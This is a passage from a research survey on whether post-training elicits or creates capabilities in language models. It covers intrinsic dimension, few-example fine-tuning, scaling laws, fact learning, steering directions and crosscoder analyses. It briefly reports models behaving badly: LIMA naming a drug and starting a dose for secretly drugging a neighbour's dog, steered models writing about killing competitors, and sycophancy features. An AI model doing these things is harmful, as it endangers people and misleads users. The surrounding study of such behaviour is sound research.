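A supporter of the selection view can explain almost any result by saying that the ability was latent in the base model. If "latent" means only that the model gives the output a probability above zero, this is nearly always true, but it is also true of an untrained network. A network that chooses uniformly among 100,000 tokens will write any particular 200-token proof with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. By this standard, the proof was latent before pre-training began, so pre-training could not have supplied it.

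The model that learned to merge rules already knew each rule, but that doesn't settle whether the merged step was latent too. If knowing the rules were enough, every game of chess would be latent in the rules of chess.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a stricter test based on what a model can produce in practice, given limits on sampling, search and how much training may change it. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviour already within those limits more reliable, and creates one when it brings new behaviour within them. By this test, SFT can create a capability if its examples contain something the model could not have found, and reinforcement learning may only elicit one. Li and Liu do not offer a single way to measure what is within reach. Someone who chooses the limits after seeing the result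 can still make an ability look latent by allowing more samples, or new by allowing fewer.

Researchers therefore need to set the limits before post-training. For reinforcement learning, a sensible choice is the number of samples the training run will draw, since it can reinforce only what it samples. Researchers should also say which concept or skill they expect the model to reuse, and compare the model with one that lacks it. This comparison also matters for claims about efficiency. If researchers use program length as their measure, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do, they can ask how much longer the program must be without pre-training.

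The table lists observations that would count against the selection view if they held up across many tasks and models. The conditional view has no row because it predicts that some of these observations will occur with some base models but not others.

| Observation | Rival it favours | What a fair test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Later training costs as much as training from scratch | Construction | The same network with random weights, trained to the same score |
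| New features do the causal work | Construction | Evidence that removing the feature removes the behaviour, and that it is not a base-model feature in altered form |
| Identical post-training erases differences in pre-training | Construction | Base models that differ in known parts of their text, and tests beyond the post-training examples |
| Reinforcement learning finds solutions whose parts were absent | Construction | Several kinds of test for each part before training, because one failed test does not prove absence |
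| A model acquires a concept just as cheaply after researchers remove it from the corpus | Starting-point | Matched corpora with and without the concept, and a check for indirect mentions |
| A corpus without meaning gives the same gain | Starting-point | Equal computing budgets, and training long enough to see whether the gain lasts |

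## How little data and how few parameters fine-tuning needs

If pre-training supplies the concepts, the model should have little left to learn in later training. Researchers have tried to measure how little by counting the parameters they have to train, the examples they have to provide, or the bits in the shortest program that performs the task. These counts are often surprisingly small. The starting-point view also predicts small counts, however, so the most informative results are those that show what raises or lowers them.

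### Training a few hundred numbers, or thirteen

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model. To find out how much of that freedom it needs, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze the pre-trained weights θ₀, a list of D numbers, and trained a much shorter list v of d numbers:

θ = θ₀ + Pv.

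Here P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the d numbers over all D weights, so training can change the weights only along d random directions. The researchers tried different values of d to find the smallest one that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, which is called the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model. If full fine-tuning scored 85%, for example, the target was 76.5%.

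The table gives their estimates for two yes-or-no tasks. BERT and RoBERTa are older language models that learned by filling in missing words.

| Pre-trained model | Do two sentences mean the same? (about 3,700 examples) | Do two questions mean the same? (about 363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

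RoBERTa-Large has several hundred million weights, yet training 207 numbers was enough to reach 90% of full performance on the first task. The true minimum may be lower, because random directions are unlikely to be the best ones. However, 90% is a lenient target on a yes-or-no task, where always giving the more common answer is right at least half the time.

Pre-training lowers the intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates, up to 200,000. The dimension kept falling, although pre-training did not use the tasks' data. Harder tasks had a higher dimension throughout. Among existing models, larger ones generally had lower intrinsic dimensions, but their pre-training also differed, so size may not be the only cause.

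These results also help explain why fine-tuning a huge model on a few thousand examples does not simply make it memorise them. For models trained in this restricted way on m examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues prove that the error rate on new examples exceeds the error rate on the training examples by at most order √(d/m). The model's full size does not appear in the bound. But the directions are random and have no special connection with paraphrase or any other concept, so the starting-point view can explain these results too.

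The most extreme recent result concerns reasoning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed each weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the few directions along which W has the largest effect. The matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ. Many matrices can share the same vᵢ, so training can adjust as few as one number in total. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method to derive limits on overfitting in RLVR.

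The size of the improvement on GSM8K is unclear because Morris and colleagues give two starting scores for the model: 76% and, from another group's measurement, 88.2%. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 gave about two-thirds of the full gain.

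Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so 26 bytes is not the size of the update needed to turn a base model into a reasoning model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. *Tina* (2025), a study of reasoning models trained with LoRA, similarly proposes that small updates mainly teach the format of a reasoned answer. Qwen models also needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to do equally well. One possible reason is that Qwen's pre-training text included similar problems. If so, the content of the corpus reduced the number of parameters that had to be trained, but the reduction would partly reflect familiarity with the test.

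### A thousand examples, or three

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with responses. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. To evaluate the resulting model, LIMA, they showed crowd workers its responses to 300 prompts beside those of other models. The workers rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

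More data of the same kind did not help. When Zhou and colleagues gave a smaller LLaMA model up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, its helpfulness score, as judged by ChatGPT, stayed flat. But adding 30 conversations, a new kind of example, to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had already learned to do this in pre-training.

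LIMA learned when to refuse much less reliably from its 1,000 examples, only 13 of which dealt with harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA named a drug and began to explain the dose.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced fine-tuning with prompting. They gave base models a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful prompts. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. For the weaker Llama-2-7B, the fine-tuned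 version still did better, averaging 4.47 compared with 4.33 for the base model. Lin and colleagues accept that coding and mathematics may still require fine-tuning.

They also let fine-tuned models write answers and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. For Llama-2-7B, the fine-tuned model's token was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time. The biggest differences were mostly in words that set the style or express caution, such as "However" and "sorry". This comparison understates the effect of fine-tuning, because at each position the base model was given everything the fine-tuned model had already written. A single different token near the start can determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal.

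Judges of overall quality can also miss whether an answer is correct. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems using the LIMA study's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time.

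On tasks with definite answers, they found that accuracy P, in per cent, was close to a power law in the number of examples D:

P = a · D^(1/b).

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The formula gives 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for 7,500, so each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. Accuracy would reach 100% at around 280,000 examples, so the formula must fail before that. The gains were much smaller in coding, where b was 23.43 and ten times as many examples multiplied accuracy by only about 1.1.

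These results are evidence against the claim that a small set of examples is enough for any task. The abilities may still come from pre-training, since a model that can already solve a problem occasionally may need thousands of examples to solve it reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that the better base models outperformed the weaker ones at every amount of fine-tuning data.

### What pre-training is worth in examples

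To call 1,000 examples few, one needs to know how many the same network would need without pre-training. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, worked this out for Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on English text first. For each pre-trained model, they estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict Python equally well. This extra amount, the effective data transferred, followed

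D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For pre-training on English, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on only 300,000 characters of Python, and pre-training was worth about 1,000 times that much additional Python data (the fitted formula gives closer to 500). Under the formula, this multiplier, D_T/D_F, becomes about 6.6 times smaller with ten times as much fine-tuning data and about 2.4 times larger with a model ten times the size. Pre-training therefore helps most, relative to the amount of fine-tuning data, when that data is scarce and the model is large.

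The subject of the pre-training text mattered too. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β did not change. Based on these figures, the effective data transferred is about four times as large with 300,000 characters of Python. This fits poorly with the starting-point view, which holds that the subject of the corpus makes little difference. However, other programming languages share both concepts (such as loops) and surface features (such as brackets) with Python, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

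Pre-training can also hurt performance. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models performed better if they started from scratch than if they had been pre-trained on English. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and suggest that pre-training had made the weights less able to absorb new information, though they did not rule out that better training settings would fix the problem.

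Their experiments cover only Python prediction, so the numbers may not carry over to preference training or reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extends the approach by varying the amount of pre-training. Its formula includes a "transfer gap", the shortfall that would remain for a given amount of fine-tuning data even after unlimited pre-training on the same kind of text. When this gap is large, only more fine-tuning data or different pre-training text can close it.

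### The shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score on the task using the pre-trained model. This definition puts trained parameters and training examples on the same scale.

To estimate it, they wrote three kinds of Python program, each of which gives an upper limit. One puts a stored prompt in front of each question, another fine-tunes the model on stored examples before answering, and the last adds stored weights to the model. A program's length includes the script and everything stored in it, but not standard software libraries. The programs use the model to compress stored text. A token that the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

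On their own, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Instruction following needed longer programs, and scores reached their maximum at slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Prompts generally made the best short programs, stored examples the best medium-length ones and stored weights the best long ones.

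None of this worked without pre-training. Olmo 3 7B with random weights solved at most 1.1% of the mathematics problems, whatever program the researchers tried, while the pre-trained model's best score was 67.6%.

Reaching a base model's best score can still require a long program. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics levelled off only when the program reached 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, made little difference, and the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it far easier to reach.

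The figure of 6.2 gigabytes is probably much too high. It is about the size of a full copy of SmolLM3's weights, whereas the mathematics training set is only about 4 megabytes. In principle, a program could store the training set and repeat the fine-tuning instead of storing the resulting weights. Olmo 3 7B needed only 5 million bits, about 0.6 megabytes, to reach its own best score.

The drop after post-training is also hard to interpret because the developers of both models included the training data for the mathematics and instruction-following tests in post-training. The post-trained weights therefore already contained information that a program had to supply to the base model. Some of that information may have been new to the model during post-training, so the drop does not show that post-training only brought out what the model had learned in pre-training.

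### How many bits feedback can carry

Preference training gives a model very little information by this measure. A judgement between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. Even 50,000 judgements carry at most 50,000 bits, or 6.25 kilobytes. The real amount is usually smaller, because some judgements are predictable. If one response has an 88% chance of winning, the result carries on average

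−0.88 log₂ 0.88 − 0.12 log₂ 0.12 ≈ 0.53 bits.

At that rate, 50,000 judgements carry about 3.3 kilobytes, and some of this only reflects raters' inconsistency.

The limit applies to the judgements, not the responses. If the model in training writes both responses, their text contains no information about what raters want. But in the preference data for Olmo 3, a stronger outside model wrote the preferred responses, so their text could also teach the model something.

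Demonstrations carry more information than comparisons. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model needed two bits per token to encode them. They would then carry 1.5 million bits, or about 188 kilobytes, which is 30 times the limit for 50,000 comparisons. But much of that information would concern the subject and wording of particular answers rather than how an assistant should behave.

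Morris and colleagues argue that SFT does worse than reinforcement learning when only a few parameters can change because SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of a demonstration, including irrelevant details. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per answer, and that bit concerns only whether the answer succeeded. With 13 trained parameters, SFT reached 83% on GSM8K and reinforcement learning reached 91%. With 120, the scores were 84% and 95%. The reinforcement learning run used 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, so its rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, while the 13 trained parameters could hold only 208 bits.

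Such small amounts suggest that later training selects among concepts the model already has. This takes little information, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item from a list of a million. If a base model already represents honesty and flattery, a few kilobytes, or roughly a thousand words of plain text, are plenty to indicate which to strengthen. Otherwise, the same few kilobytes would have to convey what honesty is.

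But a short description can also produce something new. A short program with the rules of Go and a learning procedure can reach a superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaZero did this in 140 million games, according to Hernandez and colleagues. Its strategy came from computation, not from anything programmed in. Preference training also uses a great deal of computation, some of it on text the model writes itself, so a small number of bits from raters does not limit how much the model can change. A new concept might also be a simple combination of old ones, which would take few bits to specify.

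The number of comparisons needed to learn a preference would be stronger evidence if a network without pre-training needed far more to learn the same one. This number may also differ between base models that predict text equally well.

### New facts are slow to learn

Facts allow a more direct test because researchers can check which ones a base model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested Google's base model PaLM 2-S with questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question with ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

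The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The weights, format and training procedure were the same for both, so the weights being easy to train in general would not explain the difference. This supports the selection view for factual knowledge, though unknown facts may also tend to involve rarer names, which could account for part of the delay.

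After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, but at a cost to what it knew before. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the test facts it had known best fell from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point to 55.8%. Across their mixtures, overall test accuracy in per cent was roughly

36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, as fractions of the whole training set. Learning known examples therefore helped about as much as learning unknown ones hurt. The researchers believe that unknown examples teach the model to give answers its knowledge does not support. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

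Their results also suggest that fine-tuning affects more than style. Test accuracy was 43.6% after training on facts the model sometimes got right, compared with 40.5% after training on facts it always got right. The format was identical, so the choice of facts must have affected how well the model used its existing knowledge.

This study used a single model, but later work is consistent with its findings. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged a model's knowledge of the people it had learned about in pre-training, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which would explain some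 of the errors.

Fine-tuning can still add usable facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its pre-training data ended, then tested it on multi-step questions that used those facts, such as naming the father of the most-streamed artist of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. It rose from 27% to 55% for a version already trained on multi-step questions about older facts, so earlier post-training had made the model better at using new information.

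Facts such as a news event or the location of a small town are also especially hard to teach with little fine-tuning, because a model cannot work them out from what it already knows. A new skill or value may be easier to build from familiar parts, so slow learning of facts is only weak evidence that skills and values would be slow to learn too.

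## Whether later training reuses the base model's internal features

Small updates and a few kilobytes of feedback can be enough if later training only has to select concepts the model already has. In that case, researchers should be able to find those concepts in the base model and show that the post-trained model still uses them. Most attempts to show this add a direction from one model to the other's activations. Another method is to learn a single dictionary of features for both models and look for entries that only one of them uses.

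### Traits that form early in pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through the training of Olmo 3 7B: Evil, Sycophantic (agreeing with people whether or not they are right), Impolite and Humorous. They used 17 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), ten of them from roughly the first 2% of the run.

At each checkpoint, they extracted a direction v for each trait using the method described earlier, with paired prompts about Alex. They kept only continuations that scored above 50 out of 100 for both the intended character and coherence.

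To test the direction, they gave a model 20 new prompts that did not mention the trait. While it wrote, they changed its activations h at one layer to

h + c · μ · v / |v|.

|v| is the length of v, and μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer in the steered model. The constant c, usually 0.5 for Olmo, sets the size of the push as a fraction of μ. Activations vary widely in size over training, so without this scaling the same push could be strong at one checkpoint and weak at another.

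The first effective directions appeared about 0.22% of the way through pre-training, after roughly 13 billion tokens. The Evil direction already had nearly its full effect by then, while the Humorous direction was still weak at the end of pre-training. At the 0.34% checkpoint, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by making things nobody else could produce. With the Evil direction added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". The traits may have formed earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text.

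Any large push might disturb a model, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested random directions and directions computed after shuffling the labels that marked which continuations had the trait. The real directions had 3 to 10 times as much effect as these controls.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the directions from base checkpoints to the post-trained model. Even directions from early checkpoints raised the trait scores, and those from later checkpoints generally raised them more. They conclude that post-training inherits these directions and only adjusts their strength.

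The angles between the directions make that conclusion less certain. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the earliest directions and those from the end of pre-training was only about 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine very close to 0, so the early and late directions are clearly related. But they are far from identical, and the steering effect may come from the part they share.

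Different directions can also steer a model toward the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three directions for Evil from the final base model, using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The directions had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet steering with each one made the model's text more evil. At least some of them must therefore differ from whatever direction the model uses when it produces evil text unprompted.

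Post-training changed how well steering worked. SFT weakened steering only toward Impolite, probably because the demonstrations were polite. Evil became easier to bring out after SFT. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because directions are easier to extract from post-trained models, but that cannot explain cases where the direction comes from a base checkpoint. DPO, which trains on responses to avoid as well as on good ones, weakened steering toward Evil and Sycophantic, and RLVR made little further difference.

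Results for a second model, Apertus 8B, were less consistent. Evil directions taken from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model, while early directions for Impolite and Sycophantic mostly still worked. Evil was steered less strongly (c = 0.3, compared with 0.7 and 0.5 for the other two), which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a direction that forms early will not necessarily remain usable after later training.

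### The Assistant before and after post-training

Developers mostly want to suppress those four traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked instead for the character that developers want to produce. They told three post-trained models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. They also collected answers that the models gave as themselves. The axis is a difference of averages:

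a = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation in the other roles).

Consultants and reviewers lie near the Assistant's end of this axis, and ghosts, bards and hermits lie towards the other. Steering a model away from the Assistant's end made it more likely to take on another identity. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

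To test whether post-training had created the axis, Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. Given openings such as "My job is to", the base models then wrote more often about being therapists or consultants and less often about religious callings. They completed "I would describe myself as" with more words like "friendly" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters from pre-training, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

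This is good evidence that part of the axis existed before post-training. It is much weaker evidence about how large the new part is, because if post-training had introduced something the base model couldn't use, adding it to the base model might have had no recognisable effect.

Lu and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma on the answers that the post-trained version had written in its various roles. The main directions along which the roles differed were nearly identical in the two models. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters when it processes their answers. However, both models processed the same text, so some of the agreement may come from obvious differences between the roles' answers, such as a bard's vocabulary.

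### An old direction with a new effect

Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one line of thought to try another, typically after writing "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

The reasoning model worked through 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues ran both the base and reasoning models on this text and recorded their activations 8 to 13 tokens before each marked place, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. For each model, they subtracted the average activation at such positions in general to get a direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

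Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction did. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model's direction did not simply favour words like "wait" in the output, so it seems to encode something more abstract. It may indicate when an argument is running into trouble, which would help a model predict what a writer will do next, but nobody has established this.

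Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The concept fits the selection view, since the model did not have to learn it from nothing. But its connection to the behaviour was missing from the base model or too weak to detect, so a supporter of the construction view could reasonably call that connection new. Ward and colleagues describe fine-tuning as forming new circuits from old representations.

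The paper presents the result as a proof that such representations exist, and it tested only one reasoning model. The direction was active in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Adding random noise also made "Wait" somewhat more common, though much less than adding the direction did. Other representations must contribute to backtracking, and some may have appeared during fine-tuning.

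### Comparing two models with one dictionary

All these experiments begin with a behaviour that researchers chose. A crosscoder can find differences that nobody thought to look for. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. For each piece of text x, it gives every feature j a single activation fⱼ(x), which both models share. It also gives the feature a separate direction in each model, and uses these to reconstruct both sets of activations:

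base model: h ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(base) + constant,

post-trained model: h ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(post) + constant.

A feature that both models use needs a direction in each model that is long enough to contribute to the reconstruction. If only the post-trained model uses the feature, its base direction should shrink towards zero length. Researchers have therefore counted features whose base direction has almost zero length as products of post-training.

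*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features are not new. They appear new because of the training penalty that keeps the number of active features small, which increases with the length of each active feature's direction.

Suppose a concept contributes 5 units to the post-trained model's activations and 1 unit to the base model's, and the penalty charges 2 for each unit the crosscoder reconstructs. If it reconstructs u units of a true contribution t, the cost is

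(t − u)² + 2u.

The loss is lowest at u = 4 for the post-trained model and at u = 0 for the base model. The crosscoder would therefore show the feature as existing only after post-training, even though the base model has it at a fifth of the strength. The missing unit becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The same penalty can split a shared feature in two. One dictionary entry with a direction of length 3 in each model incurs the same penalty as two entries that each have a direction of length 3 in only one model. A concept present in both models can therefore appear as one feature lost from the base model and another gained in the post-trained one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of entries like this that pointed in exactly the same direction.

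Their check takes a supposedly new feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's multiple to the post-trained model's is close to 0 for a feature specific to the post-trained model and close to 1 for a fully shared one. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.2. A standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B classified 3,176 features as used only by the chat model, but most of them failed the check.

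Minder and colleagues then replaced the length penalty with a limit of about 100 active features at a time. Under this limit, using two features where one would do leaves fewer for everything else. Nearly all the features this version labelled chat-only were specific to the chat model. Later work has adopted the method. For example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses it to compare models from different developers, then steers with the features it finds to check that they affect behaviour.

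Some of the chat-specific features are easy to interpret. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" but only weakly to "When are people scared?" Another detects false statements by the user. Several concern refusals, including one that responds to an insult about French people but not to a question about building a bomb.

These features also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that seemed most specific to the chat model and split them in half by how specific they seemed. They added each half to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output came to the ordinary chat model's. Over the opening tokens of a response, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models, and the less specific half closed 6%.

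This is the best evidence here that post-training adds something, but it does not prove the features are new. Minder and colleagues say their crosscoder method cannot distinguish a new feature from an existing one that now responds to different text. About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These markers are probably rare in web text, so a feature that responds to them would look specific to the chat model even if it encoded a concept the base model already represented, such as a dangerous request.

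### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The kind of later training may determine how many of the base model's internal features remain. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained some copies with SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

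Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both greatly improved the models' performance in mathematics, but SFT sometimes damaged other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before this training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after SFT.

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to compare each trained model with its base model. For every feature, they calculated

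R = |d(trained)| / (|d(base)| + |d(trained)|),

where a value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature and a value near 1 means that only the trained model uses it. Most features were near 0.5 after either method. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, and some close to 1, along with others that only the base model used. Reinforcement learning produced very few at either extreme. A crosscoder covering all three models at once gave the same pattern.

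Shi and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that penalty cannot explain why reinforcement learning preserved so much. But other differences between the two kinds of training could explain it. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times as high for SFT. SFT also used text from an outside model, while reinforcement learning used text the model wrote itself. A fairer comparison would match the learning rates and include SFT on the model's own correct solutions.

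The crosscoders also used the length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. If SFT changed the strength of many old features, this penalty would make some of them look new. The results are therefore good evidence that this SFT changed the model more than this reinforcement learning did, but weaker evidence that the SFT created new features.

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to list the 50 most distinctive features at five points in training. The lists for SFT stayed fairly stable, while those for reinforcement learning had almost nothing in common until near the end. They interpret the reinforcement learning pattern as a gradual search for useful features. However, they trained a separate crosscoder for each point, and they warn that separately trained crosscoders may learn different dictionaries.

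Shi and colleagues also looked for features that help a model apply its mathematics training to other subjects. They chose questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right, then kept the features that were more active in the trained model across all five tests. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Setting the 50 features to zero in the smaller trained model made it fail 46% of the chosen questions on OpenBookQA, a science test. Amplifying the 16 features in the larger base model let it correctly answer 56% of the chosen questions on SciQ, another science test. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge but did not normally use it.

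That conclusion supports the selection view, but the choice of questions makes the effects look larger. The base model had failed all of them and the trained model had answered all of them correctly, so any disturbance could only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. Amplifying the features gave 36% accuracy for the smaller base model and 12.5% for the larger, while random guessing would get about 25% because each OpenBookQA question has four answers. A comparison with randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain depends on these particular ones.

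Tang and colleagues found, without relying on crosscoders, that reinforcement learning barely changed most concepts. They describe the region a concept occupies using a cone, which limits the direction of the activations, and upper and lower limits on their size. These regions are rather loose. In a test on mathematical concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, they scored 0.61 for separating a concept from unrelated examples, where 0.5 would mean no separation. A model could therefore change how it represents a concept without moving the region much.

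### Why the tools may favour old features

Marks and colleagues support the persona selection model by citing several findings that post-trained models reuse the base model's features. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. Features for sycophancy and secrecy activate when people show those traits in ordinary text, and they produce the same traits in the Assistant when researchers strengthen them. A "toxic persona" feature that activates on quotations from immoral characters also helps control emergent misalignment.

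But they accept that post-trained models do not reuse all their representations from pre-training, and they warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers overestimate reuse because they study mainly the features they can name. Pre-training text is full of human concepts, so a feature learned from it is likely to match something people have a word for, while a feature that reinforcement learning built to solve a particular kind of problem might not.

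The method can add to this bias. To extract a trait direction, researchers must first describe the trait in words and find examples of it. An autoencoder trained on a base model has no entry for a feature that appears later, so the new feature's contribution goes into the reconstruction error. That error can look small even when it matters for behaviour.

Minder and colleagues' results suggest that a dictionary can miss much of the difference in behaviour between a base model and its chat version. Using all the features in the dictionary closed 59% of the gap between the two models over full responses. Using only the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Some of that part may consist of concepts the base model already had but the dictionary captured badly, so it is not a measure of how much was new.

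Features that appear after chat training are not always hard to interpret. Among the features that the improved crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model, the more specific ones were about as easy to interpret as the less specific ones. But this comparison covers only features that the crosscoder's dictionary captured, in one small model. Features might also be harder to interpret after long reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, because chat training teaches behaviour that people can readily describe, such as refusing a request.

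Even without this bias, a direction that transfers shows that the model kept something from pre-training, but not that post-training added nothing new. If post-training left every old feature in place and added a thousand new ones, the old Evil direction could still make the model's answers more evil. To find out how much the post-trained model depends on inherited features, researchers could remove them and measure how much of the new behaviour remains. If most of the behaviour disappeared, and removing other features of similar size reduced it far less, that would be much stronger evidence of dependence than transfer is. The test still wouldn't show whether post-training had built new connections between the old features, as it seems to have done for backtracking.

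## Whether changing the pre-training text changes the values and behaviour that result

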